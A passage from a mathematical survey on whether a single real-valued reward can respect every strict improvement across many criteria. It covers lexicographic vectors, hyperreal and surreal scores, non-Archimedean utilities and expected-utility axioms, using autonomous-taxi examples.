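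For infinitely many entries, we can take them one at a time. Suppose that all the entries before a given one eventually become constant. There are only countably many of them, so they are all constant from some countable ordinal on. After that, the given entry can't fall, so it eventually becomes constant too. There is therefore no first entry that keeps changing, and since the entries are well-ordered, all of them eventually become constant. Because there are only countably many entries, they are all constant from some countable ordinal α on. Then z(α) and the next option in the chain have the same vector, although the next option is a strict improvement.

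Two results by Mandler also imply that no countable vector of real entries can represent the order of the countable ordinals. First, we can replace each real entry with countably many yes-or-no entries, one for each rational q. The entry for q is yes if the real entry is at least q. This turns a countable vector of real entries into a countable vector of yes-or-no entries. Second, no countable vector of yes-or-no entries can represent the order of the countable ordinals. Varma had made the general point in 1989 that even an infinite list of real components is too short for some rankings.

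When every combination of yes-or-no scores is possible, adding reward channels never restores strict improvement, because one number is already enough if K is countable and no list of numbers is enough if K is uncountable.

### What lexicographic priority costs

With lexicographic rewards, a criterion matters only when all the criteria before it tie exactly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) calls the entries after the first difference "irrelevant". If two options get random whole-number scores from 0 to 10 on each of ten criteria, the first criterion decides 91% of comparisons, the second 8% and the third less than 1%. The tenth decides about one in 2.6 billion. If the scores can be any real numbers from 0 to 10, ties have probability zero, so the first criterion decides with probability one.

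Lexicographic order isn't continuous, so a tiny change in safety can also reverse a comparison. When a designer estimates safety from data, two equally safe taxis will rarely get the same estimate, so their ranking will usually depend on measurement error.

A continuous score that follows the lexicographic order must ignore most of the criteria. Suppose f is a continuous function of safety and timeliness, both from 0 to 1, and never reverses the safety-first ranking of two taxis. Then f(r, 1) ≤ f(s, 0) whenever s > r. As s approaches r, continuity implies that f(r, 1) ≤ f(r, 0), so timeliness makes no difference to f. (For r = 1, the same argument works from below.) Aryal likewise finds that continuity leaves only one utility function for lexicographic preferences, up to scale.

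Defining closeness by the ranking itself doesn't always help. Knoblauch (2003), in *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences*, proves that a ranking with a finite lexicographic representation has one that is continuous in this sense exactly when a single real number can represent the ranking near each option. Ranking taxis by safety and then by whether they have a child seat fails this test.

Mandler softens the priority by comparing options lexicographically on yes-or-no tests like those of Hack and colleagues, such as "is safety at least 5?". If there are finitely many criteria, the list of tests can alternate between them. Suppose the first three tests are whether safety, timeliness and energy saving, in that order, are at least 5, and the next two are whether safety and timeliness are at least 8. Taxi C fails the second test, which A and B pass, so it comes last even though it is the safest.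 B beats A on the fifth test. The score that Hack and colleagues build from such tests represents this ranking if each test outweighs all later ones, so the designer doesn't need a vector.

Choosing the order of priority is another problem, because Pareto comparison gives no reason to prefer one order to another. Ten criteria can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. If we accept only the comparisons on which all the orders agree, we are back to Pareto comparison, because when each of two options is better on some criterion, each wins under an order that puts that criterion first. When the list of criteria grows over time, a designer can add each new criterion at the end so that it never reverses an earlier strict comparison, but then a criterion's priority depends on when the designer thought of it.

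If every moment of a ride has its own criterion, the designer also needs a well-order of the real numbers from 0 to 1. The axiom of choice implies that one exists but doesn't specify one. In 1965 the logician Solomon Feferman showed that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove, for any explicitly defined order, that it well-orders the real numbers. So the designer can't write this ranking down as a rule and prove from those axioms that it is a well-order.

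Even if the designer had such an order, an agent couldn't apply it by checking one criterion after another. With criteria numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, an agent comparing two different options always finds the first difference after finitely many steps. In a well-order of uncountably many criteria, all but countably many come after infinitely many others. If two rides differ only on one of these later criteria, the agent would have to check infinitely many ties first, which Mandler calls an infeasible task.

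### When absolute priority makes sense

In some cases a designer wants lower criteria to matter only when the higher ones tie. Knoblauch gives the example of a team of executives choosing between two alternatives, where the top executive decides unless indifferent, in which case the choice passes to the second in command, and so on down the ranks. This hierarchy is meant to ensure that junior executives rarely decide. Knoblauch also cites work by Binmore and Samuelson on games in which players prefer simpler strategies but won't give up any payoff for them.

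Knoblauch notes that some people consider lexicographic preferences unreasonable because no utility function represents them. This objection doesn't work for groups, since a reasonable procedure such as voting can produce a lexicographic ranking even if every member has a utility function.

Absolute priority is easiest to defend when the top criterion is pass or fail, such as whether a taxi is roadworthy. Ties are then common, so the other criteria often matter, and small changes in their scores can't override the top criterion. But a single real number can represent this case too, as it could when the child seat came before safety. A vector is needed when a criterion scored on a continuous range, such as safety from 0 to 10, has absolute priority over another criterion that must still break exact ties. The designer must then be willing to accept an arbitrarily long delay for even the smallest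 gain in safety.

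## Would numbers richer than the reals remove the limit?

We can write a lexicographic vector as a single number if we allow infinitely small numbers. A strictly monotone score then exists for any set of criteria, even when every combination of scores is possible. However, no fixed set of numbers is large enough for every K, and the known constructions for uncountably many criteria depend on the axiom of choice.

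### Numbers with an infinitesimal part

A positive number is infinitesimal if it is smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. No real number is infinitesimal, but the hyperreal numbers include infinitesimals as well as infinite numbers. Ord (2025) explains in *Evaluating the Infinite* how to build the hyperreals from infinite sequences of real numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … stands for an infinite number ω, and 1, 1/2, 1/3, … stands for the infinitesimal 1/ω. Two sequences stand for the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions, meaning a set that belongs to a fixed free ultrafilter. The usual rules of arithmetic still hold.

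The mathematician John Conway discovered another system, the surreal numbers, which needs no ultrafilter. As Chen and Rubio explain in *Surreal Decisions* (2020), if every number in a set L is below every number in a set R, then there is a surreal number {L | R} between them. If both sets are empty, this number is 0. If L contains only 0 and R is empty, it is 1. If L contains 0, 1, 2, … and R is empty, it is ω.

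*Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings* (Rizza, 2015) uses an infinitesimal ε to turn the lexicographic pair (r, s) into the single number r + εs. When taxis were ranked by safety and then by whether they had a child seat, no real-number bonus for the seat worked, because two safety scores could always differ by less than the bonus. A bonus of ε works because two different real numbers never differ by an infinitesimal. A taxi with safety 0.5 and a seat scores 0.5 + ε, which is more than 0.5 but less than 0.505. In the same way, a vector of n real scores becomes r₁ + εr₂ + ε²r₃ + … + εⁿ⁻¹rₙ.

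Scores that include an infinitesimal ε can succeed where real scores fail. No real score is strictly monotone on the speed-limit rides that switch only finitely many times between keeping to the limit and speeding, but a lexicographic vector with two entries ranks these rides correctly. The first entry plus ε times the second is therefore a strictly monotone score. For example, a ride that keeps to the limit up to, but not including, time 0.3 scores 0.3, and a ride that also keeps to it at that moment scores 0.3 + ε.

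Rizza also cites a theorem by Skala that every complete ranking can be represented in some hyperreal system. A strictly monotone ranking exists for any K, so a strictly monotone hyperreal score also exists, as long as we can choose the system to suit K.

### The Archimedean trap

The real numbers are Archimedean, meaning that enough copies of any positive number add up to more than any given number. Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that this makes real-valued rewards too restrictive for artificial general intelligence, which should be able to attempt tasks whose rewards lack this property.

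The argument starts with a relation, "significantly less than", between the things we want to measure. A function f accurately measures them if there is a fixed real number r > 0 such that x is significantly less than y exactly when f(x) ≤ f(y) − r.

Suppose there are songs x₀, x₁, x₂, …, each significantly less beautiful than the next, and a song y that is significantly more beautiful than all of them. If a real-valued function f measured beauty accurately, each step would add at least a fixed amount r > 0, so f(xₙ) would be at least f(x₀) + nr. For large enough n, this is more than f(y), although xₙ is less beautiful than y. So no real-valued function accurately measures the beauty of these songs. For readers who doubt that beauty works like this, Alexander offers a sequence of mathematical theories, each of which proves the consistency of the one before, and a further theory that proves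 the consistency of all of them together.

Another of Alexander's examples shows why a large real number can't always replace an infinite one. A red button always gives a reward of 1. A blue button gives ω on presses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 on all others. Since ω exceeds any finite number of 1s, the agent should keep pressing blue.

If we replace ω with 1,000,000, the waits between the blue button's rewards eventually become too long to be worthwhile. After the 1,048,576th press of the blue button, the next reward takes another 1,048,576 presses, and that many presses of the red button would earn more than a million. An agent that presses only red overtakes one that presses only blue after 25 million presses each.

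A designer could instead keep the blue button ahead by making its rewards grow, with 1,000,000 × 2ʲ for press number 2ʲ. Alexander objects that this hard-codes the right answer into the reward, which is possible only because the environment is so simple. That objection is a good reason to think suitable real rewards are hard to design, but it implies that they exist in this example.

### When order is enough

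Real numbers can keep the songs in order. If xₙ gets the value 1 − 1/2ⁿ, the values are 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, all below 2, which we can give to y. But real numbers can't also keep a fixed minimum gap between one song and the next. Alexander acknowledges that values in the right order are possible, but points out that they must converge, so tiny measurement errors eventually outweigh the differences between them.

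The same thing happens with strict Pareto improvement. Suppose an infinite list of yes-or-no criteria, where option xₙ passes only the first n and y passes them all. With weights of 1/2ⁿ, the options xₙ score 0, 1/2, 3/4, … and y scores 1. Every strict improvement raises the score, but by Alexander's argument no real-valued score can rise by at least a fixed positive amount every time. The table shows what a real-valued score can do when every combination of passes and failures is possible.

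| Number of criteria | Can it rise with every strict improvement? | Can it always rise by at least a fixed amount? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Yes | Yes |
| Countably infinite | Yes | No |
| Uncountable | No | No |

An agent that knows every option's exact score needs only the order of the scores to pick the highest. If the scores are noisy, the gaps matter too, because detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many samples. The scores of x₁₀ and x₁₁ differ by about 0.0005, so if single ratings have a standard deviation of 1, telling these options apart takes millions of ratings. Rounding can also erase small gaps. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, a computer stores 1 − 1/2ⁿ as exactly 1 for every n from 54 onwards.

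Gaps also matter when an agent adds up rewards. In the button example, every total after finitely many presses has the form aω + b, where a and b are whole numbers. There are countably many such totals, so real numbers can keep them in order. The formula a + b/(b + 1) keeps the order, but its values don't add up correctly. It assigns 1/2 to one red press, so two would add up to 1, which is the value it assigns to ω.

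By Hölder's theorem, which Pivato (2011) cites in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, an ordered system in which we can add and subtract fits inside the real numbers, with its sums intact, exactly when it is Archimedean. Alexander's argument therefore rules out real rewards for an agent that adds up its rewards and must give one kind absolute priority over any amount of another. Strict Pareto improvement doesn't require such priority. If the criteria are the numbers of blue and red rewards, any weighted sum with positive weights rises with every strict improvement.

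### Alexander's two repairs

One of Alexander's proposals is preference-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns which of two actions or sequences of actions is better instead of receiving a numerical reward. This avoids the problem unless the learning method fits a real-valued reward to the comparisons.

The other proposal is to take rewards from a richer number system. Alexander considers three:

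- Formal Laurent series are sums such as 5/ε − 2 + 3ε, which may have infinitely many terms but only finitely many with negative powers of ε. The first coefficient on which two series differ decides which is larger. They are fairly concrete, and a surgical robot could receive a reward of −1/ε for killing a patient. But no series exceeds all of 1/ε, 1/ε², 1/ε³ and so on, so the trap returns if a task has infinitely many levels of importance and another level above them all.
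- Hyperreal numbers avoid this limit, but nobody can exhibit a free ultrafilter, so Alexander expects them to be useful mainly for proving abstract results.
- Surreal numbers seem the most promising to Alexander, who nevertheless hesitates to call them practical, because all but the simplest require sophisticated symbolic software.

### A scale needs more values than there are criteria

Any richer scale also has a limit. When each criterion is pass-or-fail, an option is fully described by the set of criteria it passes, and a strict improvement passes all of those and at least one more. A strictly monotone score must therefore assign different values to a set and any of its proper subsets.

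**Theorem (Zermelo, 1904).** Suppose a rule assigns a member of K to each subset of K. Then it assigns the same member to some subset and to one of that subset's proper subsets.

To prove this, we start with the empty set and add the criterion that the rule assigns to it. We then add the criterion that the rule assigns to the enlarged set, and so on. After infinitely many steps, we pool all the criteria added so far and continue.

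This can't go on forever, because we would run out of criteria. At some stage, the rule must assign the current set B a criterion c that is already in B. We added c when the rule assigned it to an earlier set A that didn't contain it. So A is a proper subset of B, and the rule assigns c to both.

For example, suppose a rule for the three taxi criteria assigns timeliness to the empty set, energy saving to the set containing only timeliness, and timeliness to the set containing both. A taxi that fails all three criteria then gets the same value as one that passes only timeliness and energy saving.

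*Totality, Regularity, and Cardinality in Probability Theory* (Mancosu and Massas, 2023) uses Zermelo's theorem to prove a limit on probabilities. *A note on ded κ and the part-whole principle* (Li, 2026) shows that the argument needs only the order of the values, so it applies to any score.

**Theorem (size of the scale).** If the options include every yes-or-no option, a strictly monotone score needs a scale with more values than there are criteria.

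**Proof.** Match each value on the scale with a different criterion. A score then assigns a criterion to every set of criteria. By Zermelo's theorem, the score must give the same value to some option and a strict improvement on it.

Three criteria therefore need at least four values, and counting how many criteria an option passes gives exactly four. For an infinite list of criteria, the theorem rules out the rational numbers, although Alexander notes that many authors allow only rational rewards. For a criterion at every moment from 0 to 1, it rules out the simplest hyperreal systems, which Mancosu and Massas calculate have only as many members as there are real numbers.

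For the real numbers, the earlier proof with disjoint intervals is stronger because it covers every uncountable K, while Zermelo's theorem covers only sets with at least as many criteria as there are real numbers. The usual axioms of set theory don't settle whether any uncountable set is smaller than the set of real numbers. If one is, a scale can have more values than there are criteria and still fail.

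Li improves the general theorem by looking at chains of options in which each option is a strict improvement on all the earlier ones. Each option in a chain needs its own value, so the scale must have at least as many values as the chain has options. With countably many criteria, some chains have an option for every real number, so the scale needs at least as many values as there are real numbers. Some scale with as many values as there are yes-or-no options is always enough. Li leaves open whether a smaller scale can ever work when K is uncountable.

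### The parallel debate about probability

If a dart lands at a random point between 0 and 1, standard probability theory gives each point a probability of 0, although the dart will hit one of them. Some philosophers want probabilities to be regular, meaning that every possible event has a positive probability. Regularity is strict monotonicity in another setting, where each outcome is a criterion and each event is an option that meets the criteria for the outcomes it includes and fails the rest. If event B includes all the outcomes in event A and some others, B's probability is A's plus that of the other outcomes, so B is more probable than A whenever those other outcomes have a positive probability.

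The philosopher Alan Hájek, whom Mancosu and Massas quote, calls the debate "a kind of arms race". Opponents of regularity choose a set of outcomes that is too large for the real numbers, and supporters respond by switching to hyperreal numbers. The opponents then choose an even larger set, and so on.

Pruss proved that for any set of probability values, however rich, a set of outcomes larger than the set of values forces some possible event to have probability 0. This violates regularity, the requirement that every possible event have positive probability. The proof puts the outcomes in order and considers, for each outcome x, the event that the actual outcome comes before x. Later events contain the earlier ones, so regularity would require a different value for each, and there are too few values. Mancosu and Massas strengthen the result by showing that regularity already fails when there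 are as many outcomes as values.

Hofweber, in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, accepts Pruss's theorem but denies that it defeats regularity. The argument against regularity depends on fixing the numbers first and then choosing a set of outcomes too large for them. Hofweber thinks we should look at what we want to measure before choosing the numbers. Whole numbers, for instance, work for counting finite collections, even though infinite collections need other numbers.

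This reply works because a suitable scale always exists. For any set of outcomes, some hyperreal system with no more values than the set has subsets allows a regular probability measure defined on every event. Hofweber and Schindler (2016) prove in *Hyperreal-Valued Probability Measures Approximating a Real-Valued Measure* that this measure can also be infinitesimally close to any given real-valued one.

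Choosing the scale after the criteria suits reward design, because a designer usually knows the criteria before deciding how to score them. In 1969, Bernstein and Wattenberg built a suitable scale for the points from 0 to 1. They assigned each ordinary set of points a probability infinitesimally close to its length. Used to score speed-limit rides, this probability nearly equals the time within the limit, but it also rises by an infinitesimal when a ride gains a single moment within the limit.

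Hájek objects that a theory with a different scale for each problem would look very different from standard probability theory. This objection matters little for a reward used in a single task, but an agent that works on several tasks would need a common scale to add or compare their rewards.

Easwaran's *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* questions whether richer numbers are needed, calling it a "numerical fallacy" to assume that a distinction is lost unless different numbers mark it. A model of someone's beliefs can show that one event is possible and another is not, even if both have probability 0. A designer can likewise record every criterion alongside the reward, but this doesn't help an agent that sees only the reward.

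### Infinite totals that count all criteria equally

Hyperreal numbers also remove the conflict between strict Pareto and anonymity. Suppose a taxi service scores 1 for each safe day and 0 for each unsafe one. Ord's hyperreal total is the number represented by the sequence of running totals. If every day is safe, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, … and the total is ω. If one day becomes unsafe, the total falls to ω − 1, whichever day it is.

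Swapping two days' scores changes only finitely many running totals, so the hyperreal total stays the same. Raising one day's score raises every running total from that day on, so the hyperreal total rises. Pivato proves that such totals satisfy strict Pareto and anonymity for any infinite set of criteria, countable or not.

For an infinite list, comparing Ord's totals gives the same ranking as the ultrafilter method that Lauwers describes, so some comparisons still depend on the ultrafilter. Choosing other numbers wouldn't make the ranking explicit, because every ranking that satisfies both conditions for all yes-or-no options is non-constructive.

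*Discrete Distributions and Their Limit Theorems in the Surreal Numbers* (Harris, 2026) avoids the ultrafilter by considering only sets of days that eventually follow a repeating pattern. The size of such a set is ω times the share of days in the pattern, plus the number of extra days, minus the number of missing days. The odd-numbered days and the even-numbered days each have size ω/2, and removing the first odd-numbered day leaves a set of size ω/2 − 1. This explicit score is anonymous and strictly monotone. However, there are only countably many such sets, so real numbers could represent the same ranking.

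### Surreal numbers fit any set of criteria

The theorem on the size of the scale doesn't apply to the surreal numbers, because it compares the sizes of two sets and there are too many surreals to form a set. They include all the ordinals, which are already too numerous. Mathematicians call a collection this large a proper class.

A single formula gives a strictly monotone surreal score for every K. Put the criteria in a well-order and number them with the ordinals 0, 1, 2, …, ω, ω + 1 and so on. Then give each option x the score

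f(x) = the sum of x(α)ω⁻ᵅ over all α.

The first criterion has weight 1, the second 1/ω and the third 1/ω². The first criterion after all the finitely numbered ones has weight 1/ω^ω. Conway showed that every sum of this kind is a surreal number, and that the first coefficient on which two sums differ decides which is larger. A strict Pareto improvement raises the first coefficient that changes, so it always has a higher score.

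But this is the lexicographic ranking of Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro written as a number, so it has the same drawbacks, including the need for a well-order. Alexander also points out that no computable agent could understand every computable ordinal, so there would always be some surreal rewards it could not use.

### Why expected values are harder

With finitely many outcomes, an agent can multiply each surreal reward by its probability and add the results. Chen and Rubio consider three coin flips that all pay ω on heads. On tails, the first pays 10,000, the second pays 0 and the third pays −10,000. With the ordinary symbol ∞ in place of ω, all three have an expected value of ∞. With surreal numbers, the expected values are ω/2 + 5,000, ω/2 and ω/2 − 5,000, which puts the flips in the right order. Chen and Rubio limit their theory to finitely many possible states because the mathematics for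 infinitely many is still being developed.

With infinitely many outcomes, the usual definition of an infinite sum no longer works if the numbers include infinitesimals. Among the real numbers, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … equals 1 because the running totals get as close to 1 as we like. But they never get within an infinitesimal ε of 1. We also can't define the sum as the least number above all the running totals, because there isn't one. Subtracting ε from any number above them all gives a smaller number that is still above them all.

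An ordinary discounted return has the same problem. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, the running totals never get within an infinitesimal ε of 10. If every reward has the form r + εs, with r and s real and bounded, a designer can add up the real and infinitesimal parts separately. The program then works with a lexicographic vector of two real numbers.

Ord stops each infinite sum at its ω-th term, so 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … equals 1 − 1/2^ω. Every sum then has a hyperreal value, but 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is positive for some ultrafilters and negative for others. Ord treats the sign of such a sum as indeterminate, so an agent choosing between this sum and 0 would get no answer.

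*Integration on the Surreals* (2022) shows that integrals exist for a broad class of functions on the surreal numbers, but that much more general classes run into problems in the foundations of mathematics. An earlier paper with the same title (2015) explains that a general integral should have an explicit construction, but that the existence results it would need depend on some form of the axiom of choice.

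Even simple facts about finite probabilities can fail to carry over. Harris extends the binomial distribution to infinitely many trials, with the number of successes ranging over the surreal counterparts of whole numbers. These don't obey all the usual rules for whole numbers (√2, for example, is the ratio of two of them, √2·ω and ω), so the probabilities in such a distribution don't automatically add up to 1.

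## What changes when outcomes are uncertain?

A taxi may arrive on time, arrive late or crash, so choosing a route means choosing a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. With finitely many criteria, a weighted sum still respects every strict improvement. But an agent that maximises expected reward uses the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order, which rules out some scores that work when outcomes are known. For the same reason, a scalar reward fails with only three outcomes if the agent must minimise the chance of one of them before considering anything else.

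### The four axioms of expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, worked out when ranking lotteries amounts to maximising an expected value. Their theorem has four axioms, which apply to all lotteries p, q and r:

- **Completeness.** Either p is at least as good as q, or q is at least as good as p.
- **Transitivity.** If p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
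- **Independence.** Suppose a coin, which may be biased, decides between p and r, and the same coin decides between q and r. The first gamble is at least as good as the second exactly when p is at least as good as q.
- **Continuity.** If q ranks between p and r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q.

A ranking satisfies all four if and only if we can assign each outcome a real number u, its utility, so that lotteries rank by expected utility. These numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

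To see how the axioms produce the numbers, suppose arriving on time is the best outcome and crashing is the worst. By continuity, arriving late is exactly as good as some gamble between these two, say a 99.99% chance of arriving on time and a 0.01% chance of crashing. We set u to 1 for arriving on time, 0 for crashing and 0.9999 for arriving late.

Take a lottery with equal chances of arriving on time and late. By independence, we can replace "late" with its equivalent gamble without changing the lottery's value. The new lottery has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9999 = 0.99995 of arriving on time, which is also its expected utility. We can reduce every lottery this way to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and by independence a higher chance of the best outcome is better.

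Continuity therefore puts all the outcomes on one scale, and independence makes a lottery's value the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. Completeness and transitivity ensure a single ranking of all the lotteries.

### Strict improvement between lotteries

We can compare two lotteries case by case, treating each case as a criterion. Suppose one taxi does at least as well as another in every kind of weather, and better in some weather that has a positive probability. If there are finitely many kinds of weather and u is strictly monotone on outcomes, the first taxi has higher expected utility.

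Russell's *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (2020) extends this principle to infinitely many cases. The finite version is equivalent to independence, but the infinite version is stronger, and no ranking with unbounded real utilities satisfies it.

The St. Petersburg lottery pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. If these payments are utilities, the lottery's expected utility is infinite, so it ranks above each of its prizes. Replacing every prize with a fresh ticket for the same lottery would then improve every outcome. But the new lottery gives the same chances of the same payments as the original, so it can't be better.

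Bounded utilities avoid this problem. They include the weighted sum of squashed scores that handles a countable list of unbounded criteria.

We can also compare lotteries by their expected score on each criterion, as multi-objective reinforcement learning does. Squashing can then rank them wrongly. An even chance of carrying 1 or 19 passengers has an expected score of 10, which beats a certain 3. After squashing with s(u) = u/(1 + |u|), the gamble's expected score is (0.5 + 0.95)/2 = 0.725, which is lower than the certain 3's score of 0.75.

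With an infinite list of unbounded criteria, no other choice of utilities solves this.

**Theorem (expected scores).** Suppose the criteria form an infinite list and every list of non-negative scores is a possible outcome. Then no real-valued utility has an expected value that rises with every strict improvement in expected scores.

**Proof.** Suppose v is such a utility, and set v to 0 for the outcome that scores 0 on everything. Let bₙ be the utility of scoring 1/2 on criterion n and 0 on the rest, so bₙ is positive. For any t of at least 1, consider a gamble that has a 1/t chance of scoring t on criterion n and scores 0 on everything otherwise. If it pays off, it still scores 0 on the other criteria. Its expected score on criterion n is 1, which is more than 1/2, so the gamble must be worth more than bₙ. Scoring t on criterion n alone must therefore be worth more than t × bₙ. For each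 n, choose tₙ large enough that tₙ × bₙ is at least n. The outcome that scores tₙ on every criterion n is then worth more than every whole number, which is impossible.

Uncertainty changes the answer from yes to no for countably many unbounded criteria, if the agent maximises an expected value and improvement means higher expected scores. If the scores are bounded, the expected weighted sum with weights of 1/2ⁿ still works. A designer can also take the expected score on each criterion, squash it into a bounded range, and then take the weighted sum. This gives a strictly monotone score for lotteries, but it isn't an expected utility and it violates the independence axiom.

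### Three outcomes can defeat a scalar

Any ranking of three known outcomes can be represented by numbers. But a passenger might want the lowest possible chance of a crash and care about punctuality only when two routes are equally safe.

A designer might set the reward at 1 for arriving on time, 0 for arriving late and −1,000,000 for crashing. A slow route that is certain to be late then has an expected reward of 0. A fast route that crashes with probability p, and otherwise arrives on time, has an expected reward of

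(1 − p) − 1,000,000p = 1 − 1,000,001p.

This is positive whenever p is below 1/1,000,001, so the agent accepts any risk smaller than about one in a million. A penalty of a billion lowers the limit to about one in a billion, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

The passenger's ranking violates continuity. Arriving late ranks between arriving on time and crashing, but no gamble between an on-time arrival and a crash is exactly as good as arriving late. The gamble is worse if it has any chance of a crash and better if it has none.

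Allowing functions that aren't expected values doesn't help. For every nonzero probability of avoiding a crash, there is one lottery in which a taxi that doesn't crash is always late and another in which it is always on time. These pairs have the same order as the taxis ranked by safety and then by child seat, so no real-valued function can represent the ranking.

A finite crash penalty is enough for some sets of routes. If the crash probabilities of any two routes are either equal or at least 1/10,000 apart, any penalty above 10,000 ranks the routes as the passenger wants. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* likewise accepts that a scalar reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment. Respecting strict Pareto improvement requires even less, because with any positive penalty, lowering the chance of a crash raises the expected reward if punctuality gets no worse.

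### Hausner's theorem and the length of the vector

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that without continuity, the theorem's other three axioms still lead to expected utilities, but each utility is a vector and the expected vectors are ordered lexicographically. Suppes (1955) reviewed *Decision Processes*, the book that contained Hausner's article, and counted the article among those with definitive results.

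*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) gives an example from John Chipman's work on investment. An investor first minimises the probability of ruin and then maximises expected wealth. The vector's first entry is 0 for ruin and 1 for any other outcome, and its second entry is the utility of wealth.

With n outcomes, the vector never needs more than n − 1 entries. In the proof by Blume and colleagues, n − 1 probabilities describe a lottery, since the last one follows from the others. The first entry is a weighted sum of these probabilities that never falls when a lottery improves and rises for at least some improvements. Changes that leave this sum the same lie in a space with one fewer dimension, so Blume and colleagues find the next entry the same way in that space, and continue until no dimensions are left.

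With infinitely many outcomes, the utility vector may need infinitely many entries. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* states Hausner's theorem with a finite number of entries for any set of outcomes, which is too strong. Nakamura's *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* (2000) says that Hausner's axioms yield an infinite-dimensional utility in general, and that Hausner noted a finite one is enough when the space of lotteries has finite dimension. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* also treats the finite-dimensional case separately.

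McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, give a general version. Each utility has one entry for every level in an ordered set of priorities. The levels with non-zero entries must be well-ordered, so that any two different utilities have a first difference. They prove that every ordering of priorities occurs for some ranking that satisfies the three remaining axioms. For example, the priorities can be ordered like the integers, with no highest level.

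Russell's case-by-case principle rules out an endless series of prizes, each infinitely better than the one before, because a lottery over all of them would be better than every one of its prizes, as in the St. Petersburg lottery. An endless series of levels, each less important than the one before, is still possible.

Guaranteeing a vector of at most n entries requires a further axiom. Nakamura provides one that limits the length of any chain of differences in which each is infinitely more important than the next. For n = 1, this axiom reduces to a standard form of continuity.

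### When rewards at each step are enough

In reinforcement learning, an outcome is a sequence of events. A Markov reward depends only on the current step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent a goal if and only if the goal satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference.

The fifth axiom concerns delay. Let e·τ be the event e followed by the sequence τ. With γ = 0.5, the axiom requires these two gambles to be equally good:

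- a 2/3 chance of e·τ₁ and a 1/3 chance of τ₂
- a 2/3 chance of e·τ₂ and a 1/3 chance of τ₁

This means that putting e in front of two futures halves the difference between their utilities. In general, it multiplies the difference by γ, which Bowling and colleagues let vary from step to step.

Some simple goals violate this axiom. Suppose a taxi passenger wants to travel out and back by the same road, either the coast road or the hill road. If the designer rewards each trip separately, the totals for coast–coast and hill–hill add up to the same amount as those for coast–hill and hill–coast, so the two matching journeys can't both score higher than the two mixed ones. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a 2021 theorem by Abel and others about this kind of failure, in which no Markov reward separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones. In the taxi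 example, the designer can fix this by including the outward road in the state.

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues also depends on how preferences between policies relate to preferences between outcomes. Abel and Ho explain that preferring one policy to another means eventually always preferring its outcomes, even if the preference alternates for a long time first. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* advises designers to be aware of what they give up when they write down a reward, because a goal expressed that way must satisfy all five axioms.

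### Lexicographic decision processes

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* works out what rewards look like without assuming continuity. It replaces temporal γ-indifference with a weaker axiom, memorylessness. For each event e, either putting e in front of two lotteries never changes which is better, or putting e in front of any lotteries makes them all equally good. In the second case e is terminal, since nothing that happens afterwards matters.

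With these axioms, the utility of a sequence satisfies

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

Here u(τ) is the utility vector of the future, r(e) is the reward vector for e, and the matrix Γ(e) takes the place of the discount factor. For a terminal event, Γ(e) is zero. Otherwise it is lower triangular, with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros above it. With two entries, the formula becomes

- first entry: r₁ + γ₁u₁(τ)
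- second entry: r₂ + c·u₁(τ) + γ₂u₂(τ)

The number c can be positive, negative or zero. The second entry matters only when the first entries tie, so the first entry can affect it without changing the ranking, but the second can never affect the first.

The proof uses the fact that Hausner's utility vectors are almost unique. If two of the same length rank futures in the same way, then multiplying one by a matrix of this kind and adding a constant vector gives the other. By memorylessness, u(e·τ) and u(τ) rank futures in the same way, so they are related like this.

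This theorem also assumes a finite number of entries, which its axioms don't guarantee even with only one kind of event, such as a one-minute wait. Suppose a passenger first maximises the chance of no wait, then the chance of waiting exactly one minute, then exactly two, and so on. Adding a minute to the start of both options moves every probability one place down this list, so their ranking doesn't change and memorylessness holds. But any chance of shortening a one-minute wait to none outweighs the certainty of shortening a two-minute wait to one. The same is true at every later step, so each step needs its own entry.

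A finite vector is enough if there are finitely many kinds of event and the number of steps is limited, because there are then finitely many outcomes. It is also enough if temporal γ-indifference holds with a fixed γ. Every utility is then a combination of the reward vectors r(e), so m kinds of event need at most m entries.

### Putting safety first

The paper's Safety First axiom treats an outcome such as a crash as infinitely bad, so a lottery with any chance of a crash is worse than every lottery with none. Continuity still holds among the safe lotteries. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* contains an earlier theorem of this kind, in which continuity holds on one part of the space and preferences are incommensurable outside it.

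Two entries are enough here, no matter how many outcomes there are. A safe outcome o has utility (0, u′(o)), where u′ is an ordinary real-valued utility, and a crash has utility (−1, 0). Suppose u′ is 10 for arriving on time and 4 for arriving late. Then a route with a 60% chance of arriving on time, a 30% chance of arriving late and a 10% chance of crashing has the expected vector (−0.1, 7.2).

The first entry is the probability of safety minus 1. The second is the expected utility given safety multiplied by the probability of safety, which is 8 × 0.9 = 7.2. The paper describes the second entry as the expected utility given safety, which would be 8. Both versions give the same ranking, because the second entry matters only when the probabilities of safety are equal.

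For an event e that doesn't end the journey, the recursion is

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ)).

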